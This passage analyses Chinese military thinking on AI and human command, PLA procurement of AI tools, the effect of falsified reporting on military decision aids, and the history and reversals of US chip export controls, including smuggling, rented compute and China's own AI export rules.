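The largest study of the subject in War on the Rocks also draws on PLA Daily. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026), who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He narrowed these to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases.

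An article counted as affirming human command if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or responsibility for it, typically with phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and Lim says the counts measure how often the newspaper uses a given framing and don't reflect a close reading of each article.

The number of affirming articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim takes this as a promise that the PLA repeats "with increasing frequency". But the newspaper was also publishing far more about AI:

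| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.4 percentage points |

Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the share within that narrower group barely changed. Most of the rise comes from greater coverage of AI. The steady share fits another of Lim's points, that the PLA has held this position since the early years of the AI boom rather than adopting it recently as a hedge.

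Lim also found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. But in the 2023 articles Takagi read, some writers expected AI to take over military decisions in three phases, first advising commanders, then writing whole operational plans, and finally dominating decisions on the battlefield. They saw a good chance that AI would surpass most commanders. A few such forecasts among thousands of articles would not contradict Lim's finding, but they suggest that the official position allows speculation about the longer term.

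### The purges and false reports

Lim is interested in commanders because President Xi Jinping has removed so many of them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. Lim calls them the last men at the top with substantial operational experience. They were formally removed from the state commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

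*China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that in early November the Central Military Commission still had only two of its seven seats filled, after the party expelled 33 more people on 29 October. The situation was better below the commission, where newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands by August, although acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

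Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the push for AI, which Xi hopes will make up for the loss of those commanders. Lim cites no statement of this motive and infers it from Xi's conduct, above all his leaving the seats empty when a single party meeting could fill them. The PLA was interested in AI years before the 2026 purges and would probably have stayed interested without them.

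His stronger argument is about unreliable data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to send up only pleasing reports. Two earlier contributors to War on the Rocks, Rob Pierce and Christopher Nye, had warned that this would leave Xi misinformed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) also stressed that subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. Lim adds that a program that recommends plans from inflated readiness figures will repeat the inflation, and its answers will look objective.

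Lim limits this argument to systems that depend on human reporting, such as decision aids that draw on readiness, logistics and personnel records. The problem mostly affects the tools that might compensate for weak commanders. Software that finds ships in satellite images or tracks submarines with sensors is much less exposed to it.

The leadership knows about false reporting. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim counted about 340 PLA Daily articles connecting AI with the quality or handling of data, with the yearly number rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. But he found none that connected pressure on officers to misreport with the data that military AI would use.

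Readers of a censored newspaper cannot tell whether PLA officers have missed the connection or cannot print it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Lim's argument depends on the second possibility. He says an army cannot address a problem it cannot discuss in the place where it "thinks aloud". That goes too far, because the PLA also discusses problems in private. The Taipei plan was blunt and appeared in a restricted journal, and officers could raise false reporting there or in a classified study. Lim also has no example of an AI system that gave bad advice because of a false report. He has identified a plausible way for such systems to fail, but outsiders cannot yet tell how often it happens.

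### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than newspaper articles are. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of CSET, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out the requests, then read a large subset themselves.

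The PLA asked for software to combine data from many sensors, find submarines, and predict unrest abroad from news and social media. It also wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and a deepfake library that could swap faces in videos and draw on material in at least ten languages. Another request was for a language model to gather information on people's online lives so that the PLA could influence them. These requests support Takagi's view that practical uses dominate, but they also show that the PLA sought tools for the kind of mass persuasion described in the Taipei plan.

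Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The sample excludes classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They say the requests do not show whether any of the projects worked or entered service. The requests have since disappeared from the internet, which makes the findings harder to check.

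Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) were bolder in *China's AI Arsenal*, an article in Foreign Affairs. They wrote that "the PLA is delivering", but gave as an example drone swarms that it "is developing". They also listed serious hurdles, including a shortage of combat experience and of military data for training AI. The Pentagon's Replicator programme fell far short of its promised numbers, which is a reason not to treat procurement requests as evidence of weapons in service. Contract awards would be somewhat better evidence, though an award proves only that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a web page about the Foreign Affairs article, points to a companion study of 2,857 award notices from the same two years.

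The CSET researchers and Lim also differ over whether AI can make up for weak commanders. In the procurement study, Probasco and colleagues wrote that the PLA sees decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. They went further in Foreign Affairs, warning that the PLA might be tempted to use AI in place of inexperienced officers, which would increase the risk of misreading an opponent in a crisis. Lim agrees that Xi may want such a substitute but doubts it would work, citing the false reports and the PLA's insistence that commanders are irreplaceable.

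That insistence is weaker evidence than Lim suggests. A commander can formally hold final authority and still approve whatever the software recommends, which would fully satisfy PLA Daily's formula. Inexperienced officers are the most likely to do this and the least able to notice a bad recommendation. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke et al., 2026) found that PLA writers also recognise that future war will place growing demands on human decision-makers.

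Some PLA authors hope that AI could learn to predict wars without human experience of fighting them. Takagi found them citing AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game of Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But the rules of Go are fixed and known, whereas the people who build a war simulation have to supply its rules, including figures for how many of their own units are ready to fight. Those figures come from the reports that Lim distrusts.

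AI could still help an inexperienced staff a good deal with work that relies on sensors, such as tracking ships. The PLA's progress in this area depends partly on hardware, and some of its requests were for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

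## Whether US chip export controls work

US export controls have made the best American AI chips harder for Chinese companies to buy. It is much less clear how much this has slowed Chinese AI, partly because Washington keeps changing the policy. The Commission had focused on the machines that make advanced chips. In 2022 the Biden administration also restricted the chips themselves, and by 2025 the Trump administration was trading away some of the restrictions in talks with Beijing.

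### How the rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the main controls on 7 October 2022. Companies now needed a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and they could expect a refusal.

The controls also cover many goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with American technology, software or equipment may need an American licence. BIS expanded this rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A factory in Taiwan can hardly make an advanced chip without American tools, so it may need Washington's permission to supply a Chinese customer.

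BIS had to set a performance threshold for chips, and Nvidia designed products that fell just below it. After the 2022 rules restricted its A100 and H100, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which passed data to neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800 for a language model. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rules to account for a chip's total processing power and how densely that power was packed. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 with fast memory that suits running models better than training them.

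In December 2024, BIS restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It also expanded its control over foreign-made chipmaking tools through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

### Reversals since 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers and capped the compute most of them could buy. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

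The administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* recounts, and approved them in August on condition that the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. In September BIS issued a rule on affiliates of companies already under restrictions, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

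The next concession covered a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, usually by sampling. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The rule could allow large sales, but BIS can still refuse any application.

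The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) had already told exporters that they needed licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips from someone else in, say, a Malaysian data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

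Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571 chips.

A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for research or a modest service, but developers train leading models on far larger clusters. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should matter much more to a company that expects to keep buying Nvidia chips than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

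The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps controls on foreign-made chips worldwide.

### Allies and the Cold War precedent

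The first controls applied to foreign companies, but no foreign government had agreed to them. Emily Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called this "a risky gamble" in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, January 2023). Kilcrease argued that China could not replace American chip designs and tools quickly, but foreign companies could, and they would have a strong commercial reason to take the sales that Americans had lost. Washington therefore needed other producer countries to adopt similar controls, starting with the technologies that were hardest to replace.

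Kilcrease also noted that the United States gave up some of the leverage it might have wanted later when it used its hold over China's chip supply in 2022, a drawback that people often forget. The Trump administration reversed that choice in its 2025 deals. In July, for instance, BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

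Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. Kilcrease (2025) revisited the article two years later in *Choking on Export Controls?*, written for War on the Rocks. Kilcrease called the alignment a political success and credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill Washington had built with its allies. Kilcrease still thought cooperation was vital, but now described the agreement as "a single tactical victory in a broader strategic context". Neither country had matched every American restriction; for example, neither had barred its citizens from working in China's advanced chip factories.

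The Cold War suggests that such cooperation becomes harder to maintain. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a September 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review, examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members cheated even though they shared an enemy and traded little with it. In 1987 American analysts noticed unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines.

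The study also found that CoCom's list of banned goods kept growing because civilian industry and the armed forces used the same technology. A 1976 Pentagon report even favoured controlling ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to cheat. American attempts to punish foreign companies then caused crises within the alliance.

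It is hard to say whether CoCom worked. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study gives more weight to the Soviet economy's poor use of the technology it did obtain. Chinese companies are much better at using and improving what they get.

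This is a good reason to expect less from controls on China, though the comparison works better for machines than for chips. A few illicit milling machines could shape propellers for years. Training AI takes tens of thousands of chips, which soon become outdated, so smugglers have to keep delivering large quantities.

The study's prediction that controls would spread has held up well. The controls began with chips and tools, and now also cover memory, rented computing and sales to five more countries. But Washington, not reluctant allies, made the most important relaxations, on the H20 and H200. Senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Allies may find this hard to accept while the US government allows sales of better chips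 to China when that suits its own trade policy.

### Dependence and self-sufficiency

Ryan Evans devoted a podcast episode to the H20 decision in August 2025, *The Chip That Crossed the Line?* (Carson, Tobin and Evans, 2025). His guests were Brad Carson, a former member of Congress now at Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Liza Tobin, who had worked at the CIA and the National Security Council. The episode description lists whether Nvidia's justifications "hold water" among the topics. That wording sounds sceptical but does not commit Evans to a view.

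Tobin had already made this view public three days earlier in "Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI", an article written with Matt Pottinger. CNAS's *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025) cites the article in its notes.

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. CNAS (2025) disputes this "addiction" theory but grants it some merit. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades refining CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Engineers who have built their work on CUDA lose time and expertise if they switch to a Chinese chip, so they tend to keep buying Nvidia's. Sales also bring in money that would otherwise help a Chinese competitor improve.

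The theory leaves out the Chinese government. Beijing adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030, and its policies restrict foreign companies as Chinese ones become able to replace them. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Beijing is therefore unlikely to let its companies become addicted to American chips. The sales would give China useful compute without gaining the United States much lasting influence.

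The same history weakens the common argument against the controls that they drove China to make its own chips. China was already trying eight years before the 2022 rules. The controls may still have sped up the effort by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Huawei, which American officials and journalists had described as crippled. Huawei recovered with more of its own technology, including an operating system that could challenge Google's and Apple's.

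Other evidence suggests that China is still a long way from self-sufficiency. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire argued that the controls were working and that Huawei could not catch Nvidia. McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, was defending a policy of the administration he had served. But China's conduct gives his argument some support. China reportedly pressed Washington in 2025 to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips. It would have had little reason to ask if Chinese factories could already make enough.

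Much of this dispute comes from treating the controls as a single policy. Banning finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while banning chipmaking tools and memory makes Chinese chips harder to produce. Someone who wants China to depend on American chips could therefore support selling it the H200 and, without contradiction, oppose selling it the tools, which would help China make its own chips.

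### Smuggled and rented chips

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be around a million chips. Even half that number would make smuggling a major source of compute for Chinese AI.

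The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reported that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

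Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay resulted more from diplomacy than from any gap in the rules, and a stricter rule would not have prevented it. The November rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a rule that BIS has to enforce.

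The controls evidently limit China's supply of chips and make it less reliable, despite smuggling. Chinese companies would hardly take the legal risk of smuggling chips, or rent them in another country, if they could get all they wanted at home. But a developer with enough money can get around the restrictions, so the controls probably harm smaller companies more than the leading Chinese laboratories that most worry Washington.

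### Chips for the PLA

American officials justify the controls partly by China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on commercial technology. The PLA does draw on such technology. It sought Nvidia and AMD chips in its procurement requests, and the American company Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design software to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. The university had been on a US restricted list since 2015. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to charges over the sales. It paid about $213 million in penalties.

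But most of the military uses described in those requests do not need a giant cluster. Software that recognises ships in satellite images or combines data from several sensors can run on relatively few chips, which a military buyer can get through a front company. No realistic control would keep so few chips out of China.

The controls are more likely to affect the PLA indirectly. If commercial developers lack the compute to train the best models, the PLA will have weaker models to adapt for planning, intelligence or cyberattacks. This is the reasoning behind the November rule, which is meant to stop companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. The people Webster calls sprinters would go further and hoard the best chips.

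This indirect effect depends on how good a model the PLA needs. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that a rival can be dangerous with technology that is merely good enough, as the Soviet Union was for decades. Chip controls also cannot stop the PLA from downloading models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and some of these models are American.

### How far behind China is

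The best downloadable model in the world, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated a longer gap of six to seven months for downloadable models in cybersecurity, a field of direct military interest.

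A few months matter more when AI is improving quickly. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length applied to the whole gap, the leading models could handle tasks longer by these factors:

- three months behind: 2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8 times as long
- six and a half months behind: 2^(6.5 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.5 times as long

Both estimates cover only models the public can use. Leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released, so the American lead may be longer than estimated.

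Supporters of the controls can argue that China would have caught up or moved ahead without them, while opponents can argue that a three-month gap is too little to show for four years of restrictions. The estimates cannot settle this, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to American chips. Those developers have also used H800s, rented chips and smuggled chips, so the gap is weak evidence of what strict controls would achieve. They can also narrow the gap by learning from American models, whatever chips they have. The chip shortage may have pushed them to train more efficiently, in which case the controls caused some of their progress.

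Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people can use a model at once. A country short of chips might concentrate them on training one excellent model and then struggle to run it for millions of customers or thousands of military staff. If adoption decides the contest, as Webster's marathoners and Scharre believe, this shortage could matter more than a three-month delay. SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese laboratories towards training at home and running their models overseas.

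### China's own export controls

China has retaliated against American rules with its own export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and the 2025 deal on design software showed that this pressure can work.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). China would thus leave remote access to its models open, whereas the United States restricted remote access to its chips a month later. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), exporters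 must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft suggests that Beijing thinks some Chinese AI is worth protecting, since a government would not bother to restrict technology that nobody abroad wanted. Beijing may also want something to trade in the next round of talks. The draft exempts technology already released as open source and would simplify licensing for future releases. If Beijing tightened those terms, Chinese developers might not release their best models publicly, and estimates like Raschka's would then overstate how far behind China is.
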